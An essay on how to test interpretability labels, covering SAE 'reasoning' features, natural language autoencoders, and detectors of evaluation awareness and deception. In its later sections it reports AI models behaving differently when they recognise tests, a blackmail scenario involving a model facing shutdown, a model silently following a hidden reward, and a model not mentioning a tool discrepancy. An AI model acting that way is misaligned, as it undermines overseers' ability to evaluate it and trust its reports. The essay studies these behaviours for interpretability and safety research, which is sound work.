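A successful intervention shows that changing a state changes the output, but not always that the model normally produces its answer that way. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a counterexample in which researchers edited a direction with two components. One component varied with the concept but had no effect on the output, and the other could affect the output but was normally dormant. The edit passed a signal from the first to the second and changed the answer through a route the model hadn't been using. Conversely, removing a feature the model uses may have no effect if other parts of the network carry the same information.

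A successful edit also does not show which description of the state is right. Šekrst and Geld make this point about edits to prose descriptions of activations. When such an edit changes a model's choice, the underlying state might be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a particular output, since all three would respond to the edit in the same way.

More precise interventions can rule out some descriptions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends them when several incompatible explanations fit the same phenomenon. In the Dallas example, suppose someone suspects that the "Texas" features only promote the word "Austin". A tester could repeat the swap with "The largest city in the state containing Dallas is". If the features represent the state, the answer should change from "Houston" to "Los Angeles". If they only promote "Austin", suppressing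 them should not change the answer from "Houston".

The same approach can help distinguish between the readings of the pizza label. The tester could amplify the feature after "On the shopping list she wrote" and measure the probabilities of "lasagne" and "yeast". If the feature promotes Italian dishes, "lasagne" should become more likely, and if it promotes the ingredients of pizza, "yeast" should. Either prediction can fail, and the test doesn't require a judge to read anything.

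Measuring a borderline word's probability more precisely does not settle whether the label covers it. Suppose amplifying a feature labeled "pizza and related food items" makes "focaccia" three times as likely. That result describes the feature's effect, but whether it supports the label still depends on whether focaccia is related to pizza.

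## Deciding whether a failed label is refuted or reinterpreted

When a test counts against a label, the researcher who proposed it can give it up or explain that it meant something else. That explanation can be a fair correction or an excuse. Researchers face this problem when they debate whether SAEs contain features for reasoning, because they disagree partly about what the features do and partly about what "reasoning" covers.

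### Features tied to reasoning words

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, studied a small version of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Such models often write words like "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively", and the researchers assumed that these words mark moments of reasoning inside the model. To choose a list of such words, they compared R1's chains of thought with reference solutions to the same problems. They picked ten words that were much more frequent in the chains of thought and are not common in books.

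They then scored each of 65,536 SAE features by how much of its activity fell close to these words, from two tokens before to three tokens after. If m_i(R) is feature i's average activation inside these windows and m_i(N) is its average outside them, then

ReasonScore_i = H_i^0.7 · m_i(R) / Σ_j m_j(R) − m_i(N) / Σ_j m_j(N).

Each fraction is feature i's share of the activity of all features. H_i is 1 if the feature responds equally to all ten words and 0 if it responds to only one, so a feature that detects only "wait" gets a low score. The researchers inspected the 200 highest-scoring features by hand and kept 46 that seemed to express uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

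Next, they amplified each of the 46 features while the model solved MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. Nine features raised accuracy by at least half a percentage point, and eight lowered it by more than two points. They then tested the best nine further, along with one that shortened the model's answers. They report that benchmark performance rose by 2.2 per cent and chains of thought became 20.5 per cent longer.

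Both figures are for MATH-500, but they come from different features. Feature 4395 raised the score from 93.2 to 95.4 per cent, which is 11 more problems solved, and made the chains of thought only about 5 per cent longer. Feature 16778 made them 20.5 per cent longer and raised the score by 0.8 points. Some of the gain may be luck, because the researchers had chosen these features for their results on the same problems. The largest gain was on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems that the researchers did not use to choose the features. Feature 61104 raised that score from 53.3 to 66.7 per cent, which is four more problems solved, while the chains of thought became slightly shorter.

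Galichin and colleagues also looked for the 46 features in an SAE trained on the base model, which had not been trained in reasoning, and found none. Between 51 and 60 per cent appeared after they adapted that SAE to both the reasoning model and its chains of thought. The features therefore seem to depend on reasoning training, but they could be responding to the way reasoning models write rather than to the reasoning itself.

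### Three criteria and two tests

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, take up this doubt. They call something a genuine reasoning feature only if it meets three criteria:

- **Reasoning specificity.** It activates reliably on text that involves reasoning, and much less on other text.
- **Non-spurious correlation.** It doesn't activate on other text merely because that text contains phrases such as "therefore" or "let us consider".
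- **Semantic invariance.** Its activation stays stable when a paraphrase changes the wording but keeps the reasoning.

Ma and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect failures. In their simplified model, an activation on reasoning text is h = a·v₁ + b·g, where v₁ is the direction of a recurring cue such as "wait", and g is everything else about the reasoning, spread at random over k − 1 other directions. An SAE with a penalty λ on activity shrinks each coordinate by λ/2 and sets any smaller than λ/2 to zero. If a = b = 1, λ = 0.4 and k = 101, the cue's coordinate falls from 1 to 0.8. The other 100 coordinates are typically about 0.1, so the SAE sets about 95 of them to zero and loses most of the reasoning. Real reasoning may not be spread so evenly, and Ma and colleagues offer the model only as motivation for their experiments.

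The experiments cover 22 configurations, each a combination of a language model, a layer, a set of reasoning texts and a way of ranking features. For each, the researchers selected up to 100 features that were more active on chains of thought than on passages from the Pile, a large collection of English text. They usually ranked features by Cohen's d, the difference in average activation divided by the pooled standard deviation.

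The first test inserted a few of the tokens that most activate a feature into passages from the Pile. In the 14 main configurations, this raised the activation of 45 to 90 per cent of the candidates. These figures include effects with a d as low as 0.2, and they use the strongest of eight ways of inserting tokens for each feature. For bell-shaped data, a d of 0.2 means that the average passage with inserted tokens scores higher than only 58 per cent of unaltered passages. If we count only large effects, with a d of at least 0.8, the range is 23 to 66 per cent. That is still a lot of features, though it is more accurate to call them sensitive to the tokens than set off by them.

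For features that passed this test, the researchers had the language model Gemini 3 Pro search for counterexamples:

1. Gemini reads passages that activate the feature and proposes a pattern that might explain them.
2. It writes five texts that fit the pattern but contain no reasoning. One of these counts as a false positive if it activates the feature to more than 50 per cent of the highest value seen on reasoning text.
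3. It writes five paraphrases of reasoning that had activated the feature. One of these counts as a false negative if its activation is below 5 per cent of that value.
4. It repeats this up to ten times, stopping early once it has three counterexamples of each kind, and then classifies the feature.

Ma and colleagues ran this search on 248 features from the main configurations, and Gemini classified none of them as a genuine reasoning feature. A further 126 checks in the other eight configurations had the same result.

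The two thresholds favour the feature, because an activation between 5 and 50 per cent of the maximum counts as neither kind of counterexample. But Gemini needs only three successes of each kind from up to 50 attempts, so the search shows that counterexamples exist but not how common they are. The thresholds also measure only the feature's activation. This matters for a vague label, because the verdict depends on Gemini correctly classifying one text as containing no reasoning and another as still containing it.

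### What counts as non-reasoning

The Pile includes academic writing, and a proof in a mathematics paper is reasoning by any standard. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that some passages may contain implicit reasoning, but they use the Pile because it has no explicit chains of thought. Some of their "reasoning" passages may contain no reasoning, because they cut each one to 64 tokens, which may cover only a restatement of the problem.

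Such mistakes probably didn't keep the search from finding a true reasoning feature. One of the ranking measures, ROC-AUC, is the chance that a random reasoning passage activates a feature more than a random Pile passage does. Suppose a fifth of the passages in each collection belong in the other. A feature that fired equally on all reasoning and on nothing else would still score 0.8, counting ties as half. The 100 features the researchers selected by this measure averaged 0.667, so that feature would have been among them.

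The boundary matters more for the counterexamples. An appendix prints the beginnings of 60 false positives, three for each of 20 features from one configuration. This is a sample, sorted by an ordinary reading of "reasoning" as working something out:

| Text that strongly activated a feature | Status under "reasoning" |
|---|---|
| Release notes for version 2.0 of a program | clear non-case |
| An apology for forgetting a date | clear non-case |
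| An account of stocking an office break room with coffee beans | clear non-case |
| A first-person recipe for chocolate cake | borderline |
| A plan for packing fragile china | borderline |
| A fugitive's plan for getting into a ventilation shaft | borderline |
| Checking the recommended pressure and working out which tyre is low | arguably a clear case |
| A plan for answering a question about interior design | arguably a clear case |

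The interior design text is especially awkward to classify as non-reasoning. It begins by saying what the writer needs to outline to answer the question, and then what to consider first. One of the passages that Ma and colleagues use as *reasoning* for the same feature does the same for a question about estimating sums. It is hard to see why planning an answer would count as reasoning in arithmetic but not in interior design.

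Suppose a cautious tester treats every text that sets out steps, gives instructions or draws a conclusion as borderline. About 17 of the 60 false positives, spread across nine of the 20 features, are then clearly not reasoning. The verdict on those nine features doesn't depend on the borderline texts. For the other 11, every false positive is borderline or arguably reasoning, so these texts alone can't show that the features fire on anything other than reasoning.

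The false negatives are stronger evidence. One feature fired on a passage that works out how to share 17 candies between two children, but hardly responded to a paraphrase that does the same division and notes that one candy is left over. Both are clear cases of reasoning, but a tester can use such a pair even when it is unclear whether the original passage counts as reasoning. If the paraphrase keeps the reasoning, any sensible definition includes both texts or neither, so when the feature fires on only one, the label is wrong about one of them.

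This argument works for 10 of the remaining 11 features. The exception is feature 491, which fires on plans such as "I need to consider the various aspects of AI development". One of its paraphrases drops the planning and only asserts that ethical risks are greatest when developers collect data, so a defender of the label could fairly say that the paraphrase contains no reasoning. The other two paraphrases have the same fault, and all three false positives are borderline, so the printed evidence leaves this feature's label undecided.

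Without the borderline texts, the claim that a feature fires on all and only reasoning still fails for 19 of the 20 features. The weaker claim that it fires *only* on reasoning fails for nine and is undecided for 11. Another reader might sort a few of the texts differently, and the other configurations could have a different mix. But Ma and colleagues' main conclusion mostly holds, and it depends more on the paraphrases than on the recipes and chores.

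### Two meanings of "reasoning"

The two studies use "reasoning" to mean different things. Galichin and colleagues treat hesitation, trying other approaches and going back over earlier steps as signs of reasoning. They found their vocabulary by looking for words that are rarer in formal, step-by-step solutions. Ma and colleagues take logical deduction and counterfactual reasoning as their standard examples, whatever words express them.

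These meanings overlap, but each covers clear cases that the other misses. A short, confident proof is deduction but contains no hesitation, so it does not raise a feature's ReasonScore. "Maybe it's Tuesday. Wait, the shops are shut" expresses uncertainty and reflection but hardly any deduction. A feature that responds to such moments could be correctly labeled "reflection" and still fail as a detector of deduction, without either study being wrong.

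The experiments also don't test quite the same features. Ma and colleagues included the SAE that Galichin and colleagues had trained, but they ranked its features by Cohen's d instead of ReasonScore and did not report separate results for the 46. In that SAE, 59 to 77 per cent of their candidates were sensitive to inserted tokens, and none of the 40 they examined further passed. This makes similar failures likely among the 46, but it doesn't refute any individual label.

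The steering results don't conflict either. When Ma and colleagues amplified three features of Google's Gemma 3 12B, scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 37.9 per cent to between 13.6 and 33.3 per cent, but the gains on AIME came from a different model and different features. Ma and colleagues also argue that gains would be weak evidence that a feature represents reasoning. Amplifying a feature for "wait" makes the model write "wait" more often, and the model may then check its work because of what it has just written, so the feature could improve the answers without representing any reasoning.

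Some of this dispute would disappear if each study used a narrower label. Galichin and colleagues' findings are well summarised as "features active near words of hesitation, some of which help with maths problems", and nothing in the other study contradicts that. Their stronger claim, that these features are responsible for the model's reasoning mechanisms, remains in dispute.

### Narrowing, widening and dismissing

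Suppose a feature labelled "reasoning" fires on a text about wiping a table. A defender who wants to keep the label has several options.

One response to a failed label is to narrow it. According to Gemini's analysis, two of the 20 features, 13167 and 4010, respond to the phrase "First, I need to". That narrower label explains why they fire on a text about a dirty table and not on a paraphrased sum. It also makes risky predictions, such as that the features will fire on the phrase in a love letter. A defender could instead narrow the label to "reasoning, except about housework", but this only removes the counterexample and predicts nothing else of interest. Even the better label needs refining, because it fits two different features.

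Another option is to widen the label to something like "reasoning or planning", so that texts about chores count as examples of the label instead of counterexamples. But widening can't fix false negatives, since the wider label still covers the sum about candies and the feature still doesn't fire on it. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) widens a label with some independent support. It found that suppressing features it had linked to reasoning also made the model much worse at producing formal output, and concluded that the features encode both reasoning and the structure of the output. The features could instead encode only the structure, and deciding between these explanations would require testing them on well-formatted text without reasoning.

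The defender can also dismiss the counterexample by saying that the text about the table does contain reasoning, or that nobody writes so unnaturally. Dismissal is sometimes right, as with the paraphrases for feature 491. A good check is whether the defender applies the same standard to inputs that support the label. A defender who counts a plan for cleaning a table as reasoning has to count such plans as reasoning throughout the test, including those on which the feature does not activate.

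Popper called such moves conventionalist stratagems, after conventionalism, the view that laws of nature are really definitions and so no observation could contradict them. His list includes adding ad hoc hypotheses, changing definitions and doubting the experimenter. He accepted an added hypothesis if it made the theory more falsifiable, and he required anyone who changed a definition to test the altered theory as if it were new. By this standard, "First, I need to" is an acceptable replacement for "reasoning" if someone tests it. The exception for housework isn't acceptable, because it only removes cases that could have counted against the label.

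Imre Lakatos studied the same problem in mathematics. In *Proofs and Refutations*, a class discusses Euler's claim that for any polyhedron, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces equals 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. One pupil then describes a cube with a smaller, cube-shaped hollow inside it, which gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Another replies that this object is a monster, not a polyhedron, and produces a new definition to exclude it. When the first pupil finds an object that fits the new definition and still breaks the rule, the second changes the definition again. Lakatos called this monster-barring. Each new definition saves the claim, but the class learns nothing about why it holds for some solids and fails for others.

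Critics can engage in monster-barring as easily as defenders when they say "That isn't *real* reasoning." A critic who decides that a text contains no reasoning only after seeing it activate the feature has adjusted the concept to produce a refutation. Some pupils in Lakatos's class make a similar complaint, that the counterexamples depend on stretching the word "polyhedron" beyond what anyone had meant by it.

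### Telling revision from rescue

The wording of a revised label often doesn't show whether it is a correction or an excuse. The new label's predictions about untested inputs can help distinguish the two. Lakatos used a similar idea to judge a series of theories. He called a series progressive if each new version predicts something the last one didn't and some of those predictions succeed, and degenerating if each version only accounts for the latest failure.

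Testing revised labels on new inputs also makes it less likely that one is accepted by luck. Suppose a label fails and its author tries 20 revised versions on the same texts, each with a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. A version that passed by luck has only a 5 per cent chance of passing again on new texts.

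*Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a nearly ideal example of how to revise a label. It responds to the findings of Ma and colleagues by replacing "reasoning" with five narrower labels: causal mechanism, planning, backtracking, conditional assumption and induction. It defines backtracking, for instance, as revising an earlier choice after an obstacle or new information. "The route is blocked; let's return and try another" therefore counts as backtracking even though it doesn't contain the word "wait", and "Please wait by the entrance" doesn't count.

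They also changed the SAEs to encode the average activation over a passage of 32 to 512 tokens, rather than one token at a time. For each label, a language model wrote 500 texts. The researchers used 400 to choose a feature and kept 100 for the test. After fixing the feature and its firing threshold, they had the model rewrite the 100 texts in two ways. One set kept the reasoning but dropped the usual cue words, and the other kept cue words but dropped the reasoning. Blind reviewers removed failed rewrites before anyone measured the activations, so a feature's response couldn't influence their judgment of whether a text contained reasoning.

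On backtracking without cue words, the best of the new SAEs had a recall of 66 per cent, compared with under 5 per cent for two SAEs that encode single tokens. The comparison is partly unfair, because the rewrites removed the words that had activated the single-token features. The 66 per cent recall is more informative, because it shows that a feature can respond to backtracking in unfamiliar wording. It doesn't overturn the results of Ma and colleagues, because they tested features from single-token SAEs and acknowledged that information about reasoning might be spread over many features.

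Even here, studies disagree about what counts as "reasoning". Wang and colleagues include planning, which they define as organising actions towards a goal. The plan for packing china fits that definition well, yet Ma and colleagues count the same text as a false positive. If a feature fired on it, that would be evidence for a "reasoning" label in the first study and against it in the second.

Wang and colleagues also set no threshold for accepting or rejecting a label, since they wanted to compare SAEs. Readers can therefore choose a standard after seeing the result. One who thinks a backtracking feature should fire on half of all cases will say that 66 per cent is enough, while one who expects 90 per cent will say that the label failed.

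### What to write down before the test

To prevent this, a tester should record the following before measuring any activations:

- the reading of the label, with a few clear cases and clear non-cases;
- the disputed inputs, and how each will count towards the score;
- the threshold for firing, and whether the claim is "all", "only" or both;
- the pass mark, and the result that would make the tester give up the label.

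For example, the record might define "backtracking" as any text in which someone abandons a choice because of an obstacle. It would list "I ordered the soup, then changed my mind" as disputed, because the speaker mentions no obstacle. Disputed texts would not count toward the score, but their number would be reported. The feature would pass if it fired on at least 60 of 100 clear cases without cue words and on no more than 10 of 100 texts with cue words but no backtracking. If it fired on only 40 of the clear cases, the label would have failed, and deciding afterwards that half of the 100 clear cases weren't really backtracking would not change that result.

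The tester could still publish a better label. Perhaps the 40 texts all involve physical journeys, and "turning back on a route" fits them all. Because the data suggested this new hypothesis, the same 100 texts can't also confirm it. The tester would write a new record, collect new texts about journeys and about other changes of plan, and report both results. The new texts should include some that fit one label but not the other, such as one about a cook who gives up on a recipe.

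A record written in advance may commit the tester to a poor reading of the label, or the disputed texts may turn out to matter more than anyone expected. Neither problem is a reason to change the record. The tester can report the planned score first and then any other analysis, labeled as added later, so that readers can see which predictions came before the data. A critic searching for counterexamples should follow the same rule and have someone who hasn't seen the activations decide which texts contain reasoning.

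## Testing labels for hidden states, such as awareness of being evaluated

Most of the labels so far describe the inputs that make a feature activate, so a judge can check them by reading those inputs. A label such as "aware of being evaluated" describes the state of the model itself, and no text shows whether it applies. Safety researchers need such labels because they test models for harmful behaviour in staged scenarios, and a model that recognises the staging may behave better than it would in real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess the alignment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often. Evaluation awareness would be harder to detect in a model that didn't mention it.

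### Turning activations into prose

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that can look for such unspoken suspicions. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, takes the activation h from a single token and writes a description of it, usually a few short paragraphs. The other, the reconstructor, gets only the description and computes an estimate ĥ of the activation. The researchers trained the two together to bring ĥ as close to h as possible, and measured success as the fraction of variance explained,

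FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The NLAs for three of Anthropic's Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

An SAE feature has the same label on every input, so a tester can refute the label by finding an input where the feature fires but the label doesn't fit. An NLA generates a new description for each activation, so a tester can't refute its descriptions this way.

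The score doesn't require a description to be true, or even readable. To get readable English, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which had to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. Šekrst and Geld argue that the score rewards a description for identifying an activation, not for explaining what it does. They imagine a description that lists words that activate the state, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds a claim that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may need only the list, in which case the claim could be false or missing without lowering the score.

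An experiment from 2026 on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, supports this argument. Researchers trained one NLA in the usual way and another on summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with falsehoods. The two reached almost the same FVE, 0.70 and 0.68, but a judge model found 7.6 per cent of the first NLA's claims about the text plausible and only 0.7 per cent of the second's. The FVE scores may be close partly because even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly. A third NLA, which started from summaries of only the end of each passage, still reached 0.67.

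When Claude worked a love of ancient Carthage into every summary, training removed almost all mentions of Carthage. The score therefore seems to discourage words that carry no information about the activation, but not false statements that carry some. These NLAs were much less accurate than Anthropic's, so the effect may be smaller in larger models.

### Why broad claims are more often true

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a judge model split descriptions into claims about the input text and check each one. For the NLA trained on Claude Opus 4.6, the text supported about 64 per cent of claims about its theme, 28 per cent of claims that named an entity and 24 per cent of claims about details. Given a passage on Korean historical records, the NLA correctly described the theme but also named a chronicle that the passage did not mention.

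We would expect an NLA to get themes right more often than details even if it were equally good at both, because a theme fits more passages. Passages that mention King Jungjong, for example, are nearly all about Korean history, but they are a minority of the passages on that subject. This pattern therefore doesn't show that NLAs are better at themes than at details.

To compare claims about themes and details fairly, a tester needs to know how often each would be true of a random passage. If, to use invented base rates, a typical theme fits 5 per cent of passages and a typical detail fits 0.01 per cent, then a theme that is right 64 per cent of the time is right about 13 times as often as chance, and a detail that is right 24 per cent of the time is right 2,400 times as often. The claims about details could therefore be more informative despite being less reliable.

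When Bazzani and Mossing (2026) penalised a natural language autoencoder (NLA) for false claims throughout training, its descriptions became vaguer and more hedged instead of more informative (*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*). For example, one passage was about a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA wrongly placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola Chicago. The penalised NLA described an event "involving Korean language or cultural participation, likely university setting", which is true but would fit many other events. Rewarding accuracy only briefly, at the end of training, worked better. It made the checkable claims substantially more accurate, while a judge model's vagueness rating rose only from 3.2 to 3.6.

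Anthropic's public announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), advises reading descriptions for their themes rather than for single claims. This is sensible when details are so often wrong, but it means relying on the claims that are hardest to refute. All these accuracy figures concern claims about the input text, which a judge can check. "The model thinks this is a test" is also a theme, but it describes a hidden state, so a judge can't confirm it from the text.

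### What counts as awareness

To measure evaluation awareness in a transcript, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues

1. choose 50 random tokens from the model's responses, leaving out calls to tools;
2. have the NLA describe the activation at each one;
3. ask a judge model whether each description shows awareness of being evaluated;
4. flag the transcript if the judge says "yes" to any of the 50.

They found the judge's instructions difficult to write, mainly because it was hard to separate descriptions that refer directly to a test from those that only describe a task's format or subject. The table shows some of their published examples.

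| Test | Counted as aware | Not counted |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail scenario | "this is a safety evaluation context" | "reasoning through tool availability and dataset access" |
| GPQA science questions | "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" | "Indian chemistry exam format" |
| SWE-bench coding problems | "Consistent with swebench task format" | "methodically analyzing Django/sentry code" |

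The blackmail example is a clear case. The other two positives are harder to classify because they also describe a format. A student doing homework can recognise a question as typical of an old exam paper without believing they are taking an exam. Likewise, a model could represent a problem as SWE-bench material without representing that anyone is testing it. The judge distinguishes benchmarks for AI models from exams for people, which is different from distinguishing whether or not a model believes it is being tested.

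Anthropic reports signs of awareness in 26 per cent of problems from SWE-bench Verified, 16 per cent of tests for destructive actions while coding, and under 1 per cent of ordinary use of its chatbot. The 26 per cent may be accurate if "awareness" means recognising benchmark material, but it could be much too high if the word means believing that a test is in progress, depending on how many of the positives only named the format.

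Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand, and the judge's grades matched 97 per cent of theirs. This shows that the judge draws the line where they do, but people who interpret the label differently would draw it elsewhere. *Value Leakage* (2026) draws a different line for what a model writes. Its seven-point scale counts remarks about a "simulated environment" or an "artificial scenario" as evaluation awareness, so a model that remarks only that a story is contrived counts as somewhat aware.

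### How one positive in fifty magnifies errors

Flagging a transcript on a single positive makes small errors in grading much larger. If the judge wrongly says "yes" to a share e of descriptions, and the errors are independent, the chance of flagging a transcript that contains no awareness is

1 − (1 − e)⁵⁰.

This comes to 39 per cent if the error rate is 1 per cent. The judge disagreed with the two researchers in 3 per cent of cases. If every disagreement were a false positive, the figure would be 78 per cent.

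The real false-positive rate on ordinary text must be far lower, or the errors must be concentrated in a few transcripts. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the measure to 50 internal transcripts of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, it flagged only two, both conversations about designing evaluations. This suggests the errors are concentrated, because the judge has many chances to misclassify a discussion of tests as a belief about being tested in such conversations, and almost none in a transcript about web pages.

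The researchers treat this 4 per cent as an approximate noise floor and report that 10 of their 16 evaluations exceeded 5 per cent. In seven of those 10, the model never mentioned being tested. But the 4 per cent comes from two transcripts out of 50, which is compatible with a true rate of about 0.5 to 14 per cent, so a result of 6 per cent would not be clearly above the noise floor. The results of 16 and 26 per cent are harder to explain by chance.

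A noise floor from coding transcripts also can't show how the judge performs on exam questions, where borderline descriptions are likely to be more common. Suppose one description in 50 resembles "GPQA-style question", these descriptions occur independently, and nothing else suggests a test. The judge would flag 64 per cent of the transcripts if it counted such descriptions as awareness, and none otherwise. Most of the apparent awareness would then come from how the judge treats one phrase.

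At a 1 per cent error rate, requiring three positives instead of one would cut the false alarm rate from 39 to 1.4 per cent, but it would also miss more cases of brief awareness. Even the existing rule can miss these. If awareness shows in only 1 per cent of a transcript's tokens, a sample of 50 tokens will contain none of them about 61 per cent of the time. Sampling seems to have missed some awareness in the blackmail scenario, in which the model learns that an engineer who is about to shut it down is having an affair. The model wrote about being tested more often than the NLA measure detected awareness. Sampling wasn't the only cause, because descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion didn't express awareness either.

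Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the rule of one positive in 50 "arbitrary". They recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions, not to estimate how strongly or how often the model believes it is being tested. Comparisons are safer because some errors cancel out, as they do when a tester compares steered and unsteered texts. These errors cancel only if borderline descriptions are about equally common in both conditions.

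### Three manipulations and a rival explanation

The researchers can't observe what the model believes, so they changed conditions that ought to affect the belief and checked whether the measure followed.

- **Evaluation or deployment.** They compared seven alignment tests and nine capability tests with real use, including user traffic flagged for harmful content or jailbreak attempts. The measure was generally higher on the tests.
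- **Steering.** They subtracted the activations on a control prompt from those on a matched prompt stating that the model was undergoing testing. Adding the difference to the model's activations raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure.
- **Realism.** They had Claude rewrite the user prompts of 11 evaluations to look like real requests. A multiple-choice question about a compound, for example, became a message from someone who had just made it in a lab. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the falls were within the noise.

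Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that NLAs can detect unspoken evaluation awareness. Šekrst and Geld object that these tests only show that *some* state differs between evaluations and real use. A state that tracked artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would also differ, and the verbaliser might still describe it as a belief about being tested.

The objection is strongest against the realism test, because the rewritten chemistry question is more believable but also no longer has lettered answers, so the measure should fall under either explanation. The objection is weaker against the comparison with real use. Many jailbreak attempts are contrived stories, so a state that tracked only artificiality should have raised the measure on them too, but the measure stayed low on the deployment controls.

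Steering is the researchers' best reply, because the two prompts used to make the vector could have the same format and differ only in the statement about testing. Subtracting the vector also reduced what the model itself wrote about being tested. But if the NLA mentions tests after researchers add a "testing" direction to an activation, that mainly shows that the NLA can read that direction. It doesn't show what the state was before the change.

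The dispute also depends on how broadly "evaluation awareness" is defined. On the scale in *Value Leakage*, a model that represents a scenario as artificial has at least some evaluation awareness, so finding Šekrst and Geld's rival state would partly confirm the label. That state is a rival only if the label means, more narrowly, that the model believes someone is testing it.

### Separating format from context

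Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested the format explanation on linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. The usual probe is trained to distinguish benchmark questions from real users' messages, which differ in format as well as purpose. Devbunova added free-form lines from a dialogue test and users' messages rewritten as benchmark questions. These supplied the two missing combinations of format and purpose, and Devbunova trained a second probe on all four. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as an evaluation.

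| Prompts | Usual probe | Probe trained on all four |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Free-form lines from a dialogue test | 0% | 100% |
| Users' messages in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Users' messages as written | 0% | 0% |

The usual probe was detecting format, which the original pair of datasets could not have revealed. The second probe is harder to interpret because a single opening line from a dialogue rarely contains anything to suggest a test. A probe that classifies all such lines correctly may have learned to recognise the dataset they came from.

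The usual probe's 94.5 per cent on the rewritten messages counts as error only if the label is "detects real evaluations". If the label is "the model believes it is being evaluated", the probe may have been right, because someone who gets a question with four lettered answers and no explanation could reasonably take it for a test. Beliefs can be false, so knowing where a prompt really came from doesn't tell a tester what the model believes about it.

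A fairer test of the NLA would use prompts whose format and apparent purpose conflict. For example, a user could paste a multiple-choice question and say it is their daughter's homework, or send a casual message that mentions a grader will score the reply. If the measure tracks format, it should be high on the homework prompt and low on the casual message, whereas the opposite result would be expected if it tracks the model's belief that it is being evaluated.

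### Editing a description

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also changed a model's behaviour by editing a description. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but a line of code in the system prompt rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward, while the NLA's descriptions stated that even numbers were rewarded. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in a description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activation at one token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than it did after a random change of the same kind.

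The reward edit is better evidence than an earlier edit that changed a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse", because the earlier edit contained the word the model was supposed to write. The reward edit didn't mention odd numbers, so the model had to infer what the penalty implied. As with other interventions, the result shows that the state affects the answer but doesn't show whether the state is a belief. The behaviour also depended on small details of the prompt, and the experiment appears not to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

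Šekrst and Geld suggest turning this procedure into a routine check. A tester edits the part of a description that says what a state does. If the reconstructed activation doesn't change, the score gives that part no support, and the tester marks it as unverified. If it changes, the tester steers the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and checks whether the description's prediction holds. They also want researchers to report claims that identify a state separately from claims about its role, and to assume that uncheckable claims are wrong at least as often as checkable ones.

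NLAs may be weakest on claims about a state's role. Bazzani and Mossing cite a study in which several activation-reading methods, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether changing the prompt would alter a model's behaviour.

### Why clear examples of deception are hard to find

Researchers studying evaluation awareness have prompts that are more or less likely to make a model suspect a test. Labels for deception are harder to test. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Their paper is about strategic deception, which means systematically trying to give someone a false belief to achieve something.

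Some animals deceive without anticipating what others will believe. A stick insect's body misleads predators, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. Bluffing poker players, by contrast, act on what they expect their opponents to believe. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice probably resembles the opossum. Experiments can help to settle such cases by changing what the target knows and checking whether the model's behaviour adapts. They won't always give a clear answer, since a model might adapt to some signs of suspicion and ignore others, which would make it an intermediate case.

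Role-play causes a different problem. In one published test, a model plays a secret service agent who knows of a security breach, and the president asks whether the documents are safe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro told the president they were, but it also described the agent's posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. The transcript clearly shows a model writing dialogue for a deceptive character, but it doesn't seem to show a model trying to deceive the user, because the user wrote the scenario. A tester who wants to detect attempts to deceive the user can't use it as a positive example, even if the lie is convincing.

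A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival company's model, and found it very difficult to make Gemini drop the claim. Gemini gave up the claim more easily when they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen. If the first prompt really changed Gemini's belief about its identity, then its statement "I am Qwen" was false but honest.

In an example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, it is unclear whether the label "deception" applies, even though much is known about what happened. A user asked Opus 4.6 to solve a sum with a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. Its answer was correct but misled the user about what the tool had returned. NLA descriptions referred to deception at the token where the model gave its answer, but not before.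 The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive anyone. Whether that counts as "deception" depends on how much planning the word requires.

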